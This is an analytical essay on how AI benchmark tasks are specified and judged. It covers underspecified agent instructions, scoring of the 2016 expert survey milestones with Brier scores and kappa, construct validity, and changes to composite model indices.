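A missing constraint is the hardest gap to notice. When the instructions left one out, agents finished the work slightly more often than with complete instructions, but every finished run broke the missing rule, so none passed. This result is a useful warning to people who forget to mention what an agent must not do, but it is not a fair measure of the agents' ability, because an agent can hardly avoid a tool if nothing suggests that the tool is off limits. In an ordinary benchmark, many of these failures would count as false rejections.

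Agents that asked a question in AM-Bench got no reply. To estimate the effect of a reply, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each of those runs with the same agent's average result on the complete task. By this estimate, replies would have raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, from 25.0% to 31.6% when the goal was ambiguous, and from zero to 3.2% when a constraint was missing.

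The likely reason is that agents ask only when they can see that something is missing. An agent can't easily begin without a goal, but it can choose an interpretation of a vague one and carry on. Pu and colleagues noticed that phrases such as "the file" often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions. A vague word can therefore be more dangerous than an obvious omission if the agent has someone to ask.

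Vague wording also changed the ranking of the models. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates with complete instructions, but came fourth and fifth out of five when Huang and colleagues averaged the results across the vague versions. A buyer who expects to write short, hurried requests can't rely on a ranking from a benchmark with careful instructions.

### Can a model find out what someone wants?

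*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can identify the task, not whether it can do it. (A POMDP is a mathematical model of decisions in which part of the situation is hidden, here what the user wants.) A simulated user has a complete request in mind but begins with something vague. For example, a user who wants a particular toy excavator might start with "I need something to keep him busy". The model can talk to the user for up to 15 turns and then has to pick the right request from 15 candidates.

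On average, 14 models chose correctly 22% of the time for shopping, 28% for professional work and 32% for command-line tasks. Random guessing would be correct about 7% of the time. The GPT-5.4 models generally stopped asking questions within about two turns.

People playing the assistant's role scored 48%, but that figure isn't comparable with the 22–32%. The human test covered only shopping, with five products and 50 sessions, and its users began with more concrete requests. On the same five products, the best model scored 36.9% and the median model about 25%. People led the median model by about 2.6 standard errors but the best model by only 1.2, so the test doesn't show that people beat every model. Results also varied greatly by product. Half of the models always found the right dog treats, which people found only two-thirds of the time. Only one model ever found the right travel mug.

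In a follow-up test, models read the conversations that people had held with the simulated user, and their median score rose to 49.5%. The models could usually interpret the user's answers as well as a person could, so their weakness was in getting those answers.

### The objection that real work is vague

These results support a common objection to careful task specifications. Tamkin and colleagues point out that benchmark authors work hard to make each task clear, while everyday requests to AI are often poorly specified. *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (Jo, De Simone and colleagues, 2026) adds that people often turn to AI before they have fully formed their goals. On this view, a benchmark of fully specified tasks tests a skill that users need less often than help working out what they mean.

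The objection is right about what such benchmarks leave out, but a benchmark can test for it without making the judge's specification vague. An author can give the judge a complete specification, show the system only an incomplete one, and grade whether the system finds or asks for what is missing. *LHAW*, *AM-Bench* and the study by Dai and colleagues all use versions of this method.

Withholding information from a task works only if the information is available somewhere else. For each piece withheld, the author should record whether the system can find it in the files, get it from the user or infer it from common knowledge. If it can do none of these, it can only guess, and the item is faulty. The author also has to decide what the user will answer and set a penalty for each question. Otherwise a system that asks about everything will look better than one that asks only when it needs to.

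A simulated user is also part of the specification and can affect the result. Dai and colleagues found that scores depended on how they programmed the user's intentions to develop during a conversation. They compared their simulated user with real people and got similar results, but those people were describing tasks they had already completed, so the comparison couldn't include people who didn't yet know what they wanted.

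This method is hardest to apply to users who haven't decided what they want. If a user hasn't chosen between a formal report and a short note, there is no hidden answer for the system to find. A test could instead ask the user afterwards which of several results was most useful, or check whether the system explained the choice before starting work. Both measures are reasonable, but they assess how well the system helps someone form a goal rather than how well it finds a goal that already exists.

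### Testing a wording on readers

Before publishing a task, an author can find many of its ambiguities by asking several people to read it and judge whether described borderline attempts succeed. Each description should include all the relevant facts, so that readers can disagree only about the task's wording. The readers should answer separately and mark the words that decided their verdicts.

For the question about occupations, for example, each case in the table tests a possible explanation for the gap between tasks and occupations.

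| Borderline case | What a split among readers would reveal |
|---|---|
| Machines could do every operation better and more cheaply than surgeons, but no hospital has bought one | Whether automation requires adoption |
| Separate machines do each part of a teacher's job better, but no system does the whole job | Whether an occupation is more than its tasks |
| Machines are better at all desk work but can't wire a house | Whether the milestone includes physical work |
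| A war stops AI research for twenty years, which delays the milestone | Whether a forecast should allow for disruption |

If readers disagree about the surgeons, "think feasibility, not adoption" isn't clear enough. A revision could read: "Count an occupation as automated if a company could build machines that do all of the occupation's work, including physical work, better and more cheaply than people, even if nobody buys the machines." The instruction about disruption should appear in both questions or in neither.

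The author should also check the verdicts that all readers agree on. If every reader thinks automation requires adoption and the author disagrees, the wording is clear but has the wrong meaning.

A handful of readers will find the common misunderstandings but may miss rarer ones. If 20% of people would read a sentence in a second way, the chance that at least one reader does so is 67% with five readers and 89% with ten. Adding readers doesn't reveal disagreement about a case that nobody thought to include, so it is worth asking each reader to invent one more attempt that would be hard to judge.

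After a revision, the author needs new readers, because the original ones now know what the sentence is supposed to mean. Language models can serve as cheap extra readers, and they should be included if the benchmark is meant for models. But they can't replace people, since the two groups may interpret the same incomplete wording differently, as they did with negation. Some cases will still divide readers after several revisions. The author can rule on those individually and publish the rulings with the task, so that a judge years later doesn't have to guess the author's answer.

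## Judging whether a listed task has been done

AI Impacts published no rulings on borderline cases with its 2016 list, so later judges had to decide what each entry required. They also had to apply the feasibility condition from AI Impacts' survey, that a top laboratory could do the task within a year if it chose to. This condition let respondents forecast technology without guessing what companies would find worth doing, but it makes judging harder because the public evidence is mostly about what laboratories actually did.

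### What a demonstration proves

A public success that meets the task's wording proves that the task is feasible. It also shows that the task was feasible almost a year earlier, because the laboratory was then less than a year from finishing.

The lack of a public success proves much less. Perhaps nobody tried, or a laboratory succeeded but did not publish the result. How much the lack of a public success matters depends on how likely a laboratory was to attempt the task and publish the result. Suppose a judge starts out 50% confident that a task is feasible. If a feasible task had a 90% chance of leading to a public success by now, the lack of one should lower that confidence to 9%. If the chance was only 20%, confidence should fall only to 44%.

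The Angry Birds task is probably closer to the second case. The median forecast was a 90% chance that it would be feasible within six years, and Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, counts it as the only miss at that level of confidence. But no major laboratory seems to have made a serious attempt. Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, adds that the Angry Birds contest's website cited the survey as pressure to do better, so the forecast may have encouraged people to try.

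### The Atari verdict of 2020

Most of Grace's post is about a different entry, which requires a system to "outperform professional game testers on all Atari games using no game-specific knowledge". DeepMind had just announced that its program Agent57 beat a human baseline at all 57 games in the usual benchmark. Grace worked through four questions to decide whether that result met the entry's requirements.

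Grace first asked whether Agent57 had beaten professional game testers. For at least 49 games, the baseline came from professional testing, with about two hours of practice per game and then about 20 rounds of up to five minutes. She found higher scores online for a few games, so the baseline was probably below the level of the best players. But the entry only requires beating professional testers, and here she followed the literal text. The baseline for the other games was less clear, and she assumed it met a similar standard.

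Grace found the next condition, "no game-specific knowledge", somewhat ambiguous, but thought Agent57 met it under the likely meanings. The phrase more plausibly refers to knowledge that programmers build in than to what a program learns through practice. A program that has practised a game for a long time does know a great deal about it, but another entry on the list combines 20 minutes of training with "no game specific knowledge", which would be contradictory if practice counted.

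The third question was whether 57 games could represent "all Atari games", when hundreds exist for the Atari 2600 console alone. Grace thought respondents had probably meant the benchmark, or at most the games for that console. She then checked whether the verdict would change if they had meant the wider set of Atari 2600 games. The benchmark's designers had picked 50 of the games at random from 123 that met a few practical conditions, such as having a single-player mode, so success on those 50 suggests success on most of the rest.

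A sample supports "nearly all" much better than "all", though. If Agent57 would have lost at six of the 123 games, there is only a 4% chance that the sample of 50 would have missed all six. If it would have lost at one, the chance of missing it is 59%. Any remaining games matter less because the feasibility condition allows a laboratory a year to deal with them. Grace also considered whether eight years of work on the same games had produced methods that suited only those games, but she doubted that a laboratory would need more than an extra year to adapt them.

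Finally, she asked whether anything else was wrong with the result. She knew of nothing, but suggested waiting a few weeks in case something came up. She judged the task more likely than not to be feasible, ahead of the median forecast, which gave it a 10% chance by 2021 and a 50% chance by 2026.

Two full lists of verdicts from 2023 nevertheless mark this task as not done. One is Alexander's. His table describes the task as beating "the best human Atari players", which is a higher standard than beating professional testers. It also changes the laundry task's comparison from the median store employee to "the best humans". A judge who works from shortened labels like these may judge a different task.

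### Ten tasks out of 32

The other list comes from Levermore (2023), who judged the tasks for the research organisation Rethink Priorities in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*. He counted a task as done only if an AI system had done it by February 2023 and the result was public. February 2023 was about 6.5 years after the survey, but he compared the results with the forecasts for 5.5 years because the definition gives a laboratory a year to do the task.

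By this rule, 10 tasks were done and 22 were not. Levermore's 90% interval ran from 7 to 15, extending further above his count than below it, which makes sense because his rule misses private successes and tasks that nobody attempted. When a reader asked about the unattempted tasks, he named four: Angry Birds, laundry, and the Go and Atari tasks with limited practice. He guessed a 40–50% chance that laboratories would have managed two of them if they had tried a year earlier, but he put little weight on that guess.

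### The phrases behind the disputes

Several of the 32 verdicts were controversial, and most of the arguments came down to a few words.

The Python entry asks a system to write code for simple algorithms such as quicksort, a standard way of sorting a list, when it "is given only" a definition of a sorted list and several examples of quicksort at work. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts at first disagreed that the task was done, because models such as OpenAI's Codex learn from public code, which includes many copies of quicksort. Levermore replied that "given" refers to what the system receives when it does the task, and that a limit on training would have been worded "trained only on". The condition can't rule out all other training, because a system that had seen only a definition and a few lists couldn't know Python. But it could still exclude systems trained on quicksort programs, in which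 case Codex would fail.

The sorting task requires a system to learn to sort lists much longer than any it trained on, "without being given the form of the solution". Levermore's evidence was a method that sorted up to a billion numbers and was on average 3.38 times as fast as a standard C++ routine. Stein-Perlman felt strongly that language models shouldn't count for this task, but accepted Levermore's verdict because the method wasn't a language model. Levermore's figures don't show how much of the method's design came from people, which is what the disputed phrase is about.

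The transcription task requires AI to do as well as "a typical human" in "a noisy environment". Alexander planned to mark it as not done because he remembered the standard as the best human transcribers, but he changed his mind after rereading the entry. Levermore relied on OpenAI's claim that its Whisper program came close to professional transcribers. Another reader tried Whisper on a noisy recording with several accents and thought it did worse than a typical person would.

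**Essays with "high grades".** Levermore wanted a public example of an essay written entirely by AI that had earned high marks in a high-school history class. One teacher had given two ChatGPT essays 9 out of 20 or less. In the comments on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, a reader reported that a history teacher had given another ChatGPT essay 5 out of 9, which is a strong pass but not a high mark. Levermore later thought that GPT-4 met the standard and that OpenAI had apparently finished developing it by February 2023. He still judged the task not done because GPT-4 wasn't public by then. If he was right about GPT-4, the task was already feasible under the survey's definition and failed only his rule on disclosure.

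Levermore first marked the task of explaining moves in "any computer game" as not done, but changed his verdict after ChatGPT explained its own Scrabble moves and gave a clear account of how it imagined Agent57 would play another game. These two examples are weak evidence about "any" game, and an account of imagined play doesn't explain what the program did. But the entry only requires an explanation that "feels" complete to a layman, so a convincing false explanation might pass.

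### From verdicts to accuracy

Levermore measured the forecasts' accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecasts and results:

Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ(*f* − *o*)²

Here *n* is the number of tasks, *f* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the task was done and 0 if it wasn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. A 10% forecast adds 0.81 to the sum if the task was done and 0.01 if it wasn't.

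Each survey question had median dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest of those levels, or up to 10% if it was lower. His result can be reproduced from the published medians:

| Forecast for 5.5 years | Done | Not done | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 18 | 5.04 |
| 50% | 3 | 4 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| All tasks | 10 | 22 | 6.80 |

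Dividing 6.80 by 32 gives 0.2125, which matches his published score of 0.21. The rounding makes little difference, since drawing straight lines between the published points instead gives a score of 0.22.

Reversing the verdict on one task with forecast *f* changes the average by (1 − 2*f*)/32, ignoring the sign. The change is 0.025 for a forecast of 10% and zero for a forecast of 50%, which is equally far from both results.

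This explains why the first version of the post reported 0.19. Levermore later changed StarCraft from done to not done and explaining moves from not done to done, so the number of tasks done stayed at 10. The StarCraft change didn't affect the score because its forecast was 50%. Explaining moves had a forecast of 10%, so that change raised the score from 0.1875 to 0.2125.

Reasonable judges have argued for other changes to the verdicts that could move the score further. If the Python and transcription tasks are counted as not done, the score falls to 0.16. If they are still counted as done, and the essay and translation tasks are too, it rises to 0.26, slightly worse than the score for saying 50% every time.

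The score is also weak evidence that the experts knew which tasks would come first. Levermore estimated that they expected about 9 of the 32 tasks to be done. Someone who knew only that total and gave every task a 28% chance would have scored 0.216, almost the same as the experts. Shuffling the experts' forecasts among the tasks at random gives an average score of 0.27 over all possible shuffles, and about 11% of shuffles do at least as well as the real forecasts. Levermore thought the experts had some sense of the order, but based this on a single shuffle that scored 0.31, which is worse than average.

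### A second set of verdicts

Alexander's main table marks 11 tasks as done, namely Levermore's final ten plus the essay. The two judges therefore agree on 31 of 32 tasks, or 97%. But two people who both say "not done" most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

The observed agreement is *p*ₒ, and *p*ₑ is the agreement to expect if each judge gave out the same number of positive verdicts at random. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. For these two lists,

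*p*ₑ = (10/32 × 11/32) + (22/32 × 21/32) ≈ 0.559

*κ* = (0.969 − 0.559) / (1 − 0.559) ≈ 0.93

This is very high, but the judges were not independent. Alexander commented on a draft of Levermore's post, and they discussed their verdicts afterwards. When they first compared lists, they disagreed about at least five tasks: StarCraft, explaining moves, transcription, translation and essays. If they agreed on all the others, their agreement was 84% and kappa was 0.65. These lower figures are a better guide to how clear the wording was, because they date from before the judges persuaded each other.

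Alexander's article isn't consistent either. Two later tables mark transcription and making a new video of a scene from a different angle as not done, which leaves nine positive verdicts. Kappa between those tables and Levermore's list is 0.78. Kappa between those tables and Alexander's first table is 0.86, which is lower than the kappa between his first table and Levermore's list. The later tables may contain a mistake.

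Verdicts also affect what people conclude about the forecasters. AI Impacts repeated the questions in 2022, and the median respondent expected the poker task to be done in 2027. Alexander counts Pluribus's success in 2019, so he treats this as a wrong prediction about something that had already happened. But a respondent who took the entry to mean winning the Main Event wouldn't have counted Pluribus, and could reasonably have given a later date. Alexander also points to five tasks that respondents had expected to take between four and ten years, and that ChatGPT did, in his view, about three months after the survey. That is better evidence of poor forecasting, although it still depends on verdicts such as the one about explaining moves.

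### What has changed since 2023

The clearest change is in the essay task, which Levermore himself came to think GPT-4 could do. The Putnam task is almost as clear under the feasibility condition. GPT-6 Astra has settled open conjectures by Erdős, so within a year a leading laboratory could very probably match the best students on contest problems with known solutions. A judge who wants a result from the contest itself would need separate evidence.

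The theorem-proving task is less certain. The entry requires a system to prove publishable theorems "routinely" and also to come up with them. Astra solved few of the Erdős conjectures under Epoch AI's official rules, and people had chosen the conjectures. The running task is done if pace alone is enough, but not if the robot has to run an actual 5 km race. The status of translation and reading aloud may well have changed too, but systems still need to be tested against the people named in those entries.

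A new scoring would be timely, because half of the 2016 respondents gave probabilities for 2026. Levermore left those forecasts out because the date was still to come. Their medians add up to about 13 tasks. The ten tasks he judged done, plus the essay and Putnam tasks, make 12. The forecast total again looks about right, but the median probability for the Putnam task was only 5%.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected slower progress. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives verdicts on ten predictions by its author, who had originally planned to rely on knowledgeable friends where a direct test was difficult, but delegated much of the scoring to the AI models Fable and Sol. Using models takes less work,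 but a person should check at least the close calls, since the models are judging what systems like themselves can do.

### Reaching a verdict

Before looking for evidence, a judge should write down the readings of the task that a competent person might reasonably adopt. Otherwise the judge may be tempted to choose the reading that fits the most famous result. The judge should also record the task's original wording, the cut-off date, and whether unpublished results count.

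The judge can then give a separate verdict for each reading. "Not shown" should be an option as well as "done" and "not done", because a serious attempt that failed is much stronger evidence than silence. For the essay task in February 2023, the record could look like this:

| Reading | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A public AI system had written an essay that earned high grades | The ChatGPT essays above received low or middling marks | Not shown |
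| A top laboratory could build such a system within a year | GPT-4 apparently existed already, and Levermore later thought it good enough | Probably done |
| The essay must also get past software that detects AI writing | The teachers' marks don't address this | Not shown |

A scorer who needs a single answer should use the reading closest to the survey's definition, which here is the second, and print that reading beside the verdict. Anyone who prefers another reading can then recalculate the Brier score. For close cases, the scorer should publish the score under both verdicts.

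At least two people should judge the whole list separately and record their answers before they talk, so that kappa reflects the wording of the list rather than their discussion. They should name a third person in advance to settle the remaining disagreements, and publish the original verdicts alongside that person's decisions.

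## What a list of tasks adds up to

Even if two judges agree on all 32 verdicts, it isn't clear what their total measures. Success on the 2016 list can mean winning at poker, selling a novel or assembling a LEGO set. A total such as "10 of 32 done" counts each of these equally.

### Five kinds of success

The table sorts AI Impacts' entries by what a judge would mainly have to establish.

| Kind of success | Entries | Number |
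|---|---|---|
| The system beats or matches people | Go, StarCraft II, Angry Birds, both Atari tasks, a randomly selected computer game, poker, the Putnam competition, the 5 km race, laundry, phone banking, transcription, recognising an object from one image, two translation tasks, two kinds of easily googled question | 17 |
| People can't tell its work from a human's | A voice actor's recording, a song by a particular artist | 2 |
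| Its work sells or charts well | A US Top 40 song, a New York Times best-seller | 2 |
| Its work satisfies a judge the entry doesn't name | Publishable theorems, a history essay, explaining moves in a game, questions with no definite answer, a realistic video from a new angle, translating speech after learning from subtitled films | 6 |
| It passes an objective check | LEGO, sorting, Python code, grouping images, finding a virtual world's equations | 5 |

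A few entries could go in another group. A program can test whether Python code sorts a list, for example, but a person has to decide whether the code is "human-readable". Moving that entry would change the last two counts to 7 and 4.

Levermore counted ten tasks as done, including poker and transcription from the first group, explaining moves and making a new video from the fourth, and Python and sorting from the fifth. A different ten could give the same total but describe very different abilities. The total also depends on how many tasks the list has for each ability. Seven of the 32 involve playing games and three need a robot, so a program that mastered games could add more than twice as much to the total as a robot that did every physical task. Grace did not aim to make the number of tasks for each ability match its importance.

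### When success depends on more than ability

"Good enough to reach the US Top 40" suggests that the entry is about quality, but a song's chart position also depends on the singer's fame and the record label's promotion. The same recording could chart only because a star's name was on it. A fairer test would release the system's song alongside several by professional songwriters, with the same unknown singer and the same budget. Few of those songs would chart, so the test would have to compare how often people played them.

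Books can sell because of their novelty. In *Toward Better AI Milestones*, a 2023 post on the blog Second Thoughts, Steve Newman gives the example of *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a 120-page collection of stories, poems and aphorisms written by a simple program called Racter and published in 1984. Newman doubts that anyone would have published it if a person had written it. He considers commercial success a poor measure of a novel and would rather require conventional merits and no significant human editing. This avoids the problem of novelty sales, but it moves the task into the group with unnamed judges, because someone has to decide whether the novel is good.

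A program can check the proof of a theorem, but editors and referees decide whether the result is interesting enough to publish. They might accept a modest theorem because a machine proved it, or reject an important one because they don't allow machine authors. Newman's version of this milestone excludes results that people value only because an AI produced them, and he would want several results in different fields before drawing a conclusion. The 2016 entry requires the theorems to be publishable "today", so the task doesn't become harder if machines submit many papers and editors become more selective. However, a judge in 2026 has to estimate what editors would have accepted in 2016.

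### Construct validity

A chart position is weak evidence of songwriting ability, so the Top 40 task has low construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* defines construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for a claim about the ability it is meant to measure. One of its examples is GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. A model scores by giving exactly the right answer. A high score supports a claim about school mathematics much better than a claim about logical reasoning in general. The problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a wrong answer doesn't show which skill the model lacks.

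The difficulty often starts with defining the construct. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) uses the example of mathematical ability. A software engineer may want to know whether a model will be accurate in one application, while a cognitive scientist may want to compare its abilities with human ones. A test's author has to choose and define one meaning before anyone can check whether the test measures it.

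*Measuring what Matters* reviews how well benchmark authors do this. The reviewers began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, reduced these to 522. Twenty-nine experts then checked these and kept 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark or substantially changed one. One main reviewer per article answered questions about its construct, tasks, scoring and claims.

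Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined what they measured and about 22% did not. Of those that gave a definition, 47.8% dealt with a contested concept, such as "harmlessness", that has many possible definitions or no clear one. So about 59% of all the articles had a contested definition or none. The appendix separately reports whether each concept has a widely agreed definition, regardless of whether the article gives one. The reviewers recorded 225 contested concepts, 203 widely agreed ones and 27 with no definition, so 55% were contested or undefined.

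Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About half (53.4%) of the articles gave evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the articles, and their average agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.524. On a yes/no question, that corresponds to giving the same answer about 76% of the time. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so the percentages may not apply to those.

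Branford and Kraft conclude that poor construct validity makes many benchmarks "largely useless". The review doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because a test can be valid even if its authors never explained why. The reviewers also found that the claims matched the scope of the definition in 435 cases and went beyond it in only 18. Branford and Kraft are more convincing on overclaiming by people who quote the score, which may be more common, since a journalist or an advertiser can repeat a number without its definition.

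The review makes eight recommendations:

1. Define the construct and say what it excludes.
2. Measure only that construct. If models must use a strict answer format, for example, test that skill separately.
3. Choose items that represent the full range of the task. Problems from an exam without calculators have convenient numbers, so they don't show how a model handles awkward ones.
4. Explain the limitations of any reused data.
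5. Check whether models could have seen the items in training, and keep some items private.
6. Report the sample size and the uncertainty of the scores.
7. Analyse the errors to see whether they come from the construct or from something else.
8. Justify the choice of tasks and scoring as a measure of the construct.

A list of milestones could follow the first recommendation by adding a sentence to each entry. For the race, the sentence could be "This task measures balance and control at speed".

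### One score from many tests

Companies that rank AI models also add unlike results together. The same model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 61 on the August 2026 version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and 53 on version 4.3 in September, after the index had changed.

In version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) added AA-Briefcase, which consists of long office projects, and GDP.pdf, which requires reasoning about professional documents. It dropped GPQA Diamond, a science test that had become too easy for the leading models. It also doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 40%. In version 4.3, it replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0, and replaced a banking test with AutomationBench-AA, in which agents carry out tasks in business software. It also raised the weight of private tests to 45%.

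These changes affected models differently. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 on the August version, two points above Astra, but 51 on version 4.3, two points below Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Scores also changed in August when Artificial Analysis replaced the models that grade three of the tests and updated a fourth. Most scores changed by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7.

On version 4.3 of the index, Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 and led GPT-5.6 Sol by six points. On version 4.2, it had led Sol by four points. The two new tests account for more than a third of the six-point lead. Astra led Sol by 19.2 points on Terminal-Bench, which has a weight of 10% in version 4.3, and this adds about 1.9 points to its overall lead. It led by about 9 points on AutomationBench-AA, which has a weight of 5%, and this adds another 0.4.

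Scores on individual tests are also comparable if the test and its grader haven't changed, and they can matter more than the total. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Astra scored about 45 Elo points below Sol on GDPval-AA, a test based on work from 44 occupations. A buyer who needs similar work done might prefer Sol despite its lower total.

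The weights also determine how much one kind of success counts relative to another. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 converts a model's AA-Briefcase rating to a score of (Elo − 500)/2000 and gives it a weight of 15%, so a gain of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points to the index. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks and a weight of 10%, so reliably solving one more task adds 0.15 points. Thus 100 Elo points count as much as about five Terminal-Bench tasks, which is a reasonable choice but not one that any experiment could show to be right.

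OpenAI's Astra later appeared on the index with a score of 57. A reader should check which version produced that score before treating it as an improvement on 53.

### The cost of precision

An author could avoid many of these problems by choosing only tasks that are easy to check, but that would leave out much of the work people care about. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three benchmarks of paid digital work, including GDPval, the basis for GDPval-AA. They expect AI that improves on these benchmarks to become more useful in practice. But the tasks are well-defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores wouldn't show that AI can do a whole job. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) compares this approach to searching under a streetlight.

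*Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhou and Shbita, 2026) studies tasks for which no fixed objective standard can determine success. It compares six benchmarks that test whether models follow complex instructions. Only IFEval had objective and reproducible grading, and it mostly checks features that a program can count, such as length and keywords. A program that always gave the same meaningless answer, such as "AAA", scored 17.55 on IFEval, close to the 19.72 scored by GPT-2, an early language model. The three benchmarks with natural instructions all used language models as judges, so none of the six combined natural instructions with objective grading.

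Zhou and Shbita propose that benchmark designers state which qualities they measure and exclude, vary the wording of the instructions, and score each quality separately. Programs would check whatever has a definite answer, and model judges would assess the rest. In a test of turning descriptions into diagrams, changes to the prompt raised Llama 3.1's logic score from 67.71 to 80.58, although its combined score fell. A developer who saw only the combined score would have missed the improvement. Someone still has to set a threshold for each quality to decide whether a diagram is good enough to use. The logic scores also came from model judges, which Zhou and Shbita consider a source of error.

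**Real-world effects.** Newman would measure progress by what AI does in the world. He wants clear milestones that indicate real economic or social impact, measure the ability of interest directly, and can't be met by a trick. He argues that tests such as chess and the bar exam turned out to be easier for AI than the abilities they were meant to measure. His alternatives include resolving requests for changes to public software projects, doing online freelance jobs, and deciding whether customers get refunds.

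He admits that success can spoil such a milestone. LangChain, a software project, had 1,654 open requests when he wrote. If an AI could resolve 40% of them and people used it to do so, about 992 would remain, and the same AI would resolve none of those. One suggested remedy is to count completed requests that AI resolved without help. This count would measure, after a delay, the combined effect of all available tools, but it couldn't test a new model.

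Real-world effects, like a chart position, also depend on more than ability. Regulation can delay a capable system, and an overenthusiastic company can introduce an incapable one. Newman thinks only two of his milestones, excelling in the Putnam competition and doing the laundry in an unfamiliar house, meet all his criteria. The Putnam is a surprising choice because a contest with self-contained problems is the kind of substitute he warns against.

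*Benchmarking Real Work*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, argues that benchmarks include too few "fuzzy" tasks, where the goal is unclear or success is hard to check. If half of all day-long tasks are fuzzy, and a model succeeds on 80% of the clear ones and 30% of the fuzzy ones, its overall success rate is 55%. But it would score 75% on a benchmark with only 10% fuzzy tasks. Matching tasks by how long they take people wouldn't remove this bias if a fuzzy two-hour task is harder for a model than a clear one, as *Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* points out.

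The proposal is to turn engineers' ordinary work into tasks:

1. Before starting, the engineer saves a copy of the project and writes down the broad aim.
2. After finishing, the engineer saves the solution, and an AI system turns the aim into full instructions and grading conditions. A person checks the conditions.
3. An agent attempts the task from the saved starting point.
4. A model grades the result, or the engineer decides whether it could replace their own work.

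Someone who has just done the work should be able to grade another attempt in less than 5% of the time it took to create the task, or less than 24 minutes if creating it took eight hours.

This would bring in realistic work at a modest cost, but turning a broad aim into full instructions removes one of the two kinds of fuzziness the sample is meant to include. Instructions written after the work may also favour the engineer's own solution and cause other correct solutions to be rejected. The post concedes that strategy documents and exploratory research would still be hard to grade. A reader who keeps software systems running also raised the problem of whether the code will break later and wake someone at two in the morning, which a grade given on the day can't show.

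The post offers only anecdotal evidence that models do worse on tasks graded by hand. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a way to measure the difference. METR graded coding agents' work with tests, then reviewed one random attempt per task by hand to see whether the project could accept it without substantial extra work. A list of mostly objective tasks could also include some hand-graded ones. Progress on the objective tasks would be easy to follow, and the hand-graded ones would show how far it carries over to less clearly defined work.

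### Publishing a list

For each entry, the author should state what counts as success and which ability the task measures, then write a strict and a loose reading. The strict reading applies every condition literally, and the loose reading is the most favourable to the machine that a competent person would accept. The table does this for seven disputed entries from 2016.

| Kind of success | Entry | Strict reading | Loose reading |
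|---|---|---|---|
| Beating or matching people | 5 km race | Wins an actual 5 km race: not shown | Holds a faster pace: done |
| Beating or matching people | Poker | Wins a World Series event: not shown | Beats professionals at a six-player table: done |
| Beating or matching people | StarCraft II | Beats the very best players, using only video: not shown | Beats professionals: done |
| Unnamed judge | History essay | An actual essay earns high grades and passes a plagiarism detector: not shown | A top laboratory could build the system within a year: probably done |
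| Unnamed judge | Explaining moves | Works for any game that machines play well: not shown | Gives convincing explanations for some games: done |
| Objective check | Python code | Has never trained on quicksort programs: not shown | Receives only the permitted examples during the task: done |
| Objective check | Sorting | Receives no part of the method from people: not shown | Learns to sort much longer lists: done |

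None of the seven tasks is done on the strict readings, and all seven are done or probably done on the loose ones. I chose these seven because people disagree about them, so the gap between the strict and loose totals would be a smaller share of the entries for the whole list. A single total with an interval, like Levermore's, can't show how much of the doubt comes from the wording.

The author should publish the strict and loose totals for each kind of success, along with the number of tasks in each group. Anyone who wants a figure for the whole list can add up the groups, but should still report the strict and loose totals separately. If the author later replaces some tasks, the new list needs its own version number and a separate total for the tasks that haven't changed. Otherwise readers can't tell whether a higher total comes from better systems or easier tasks.
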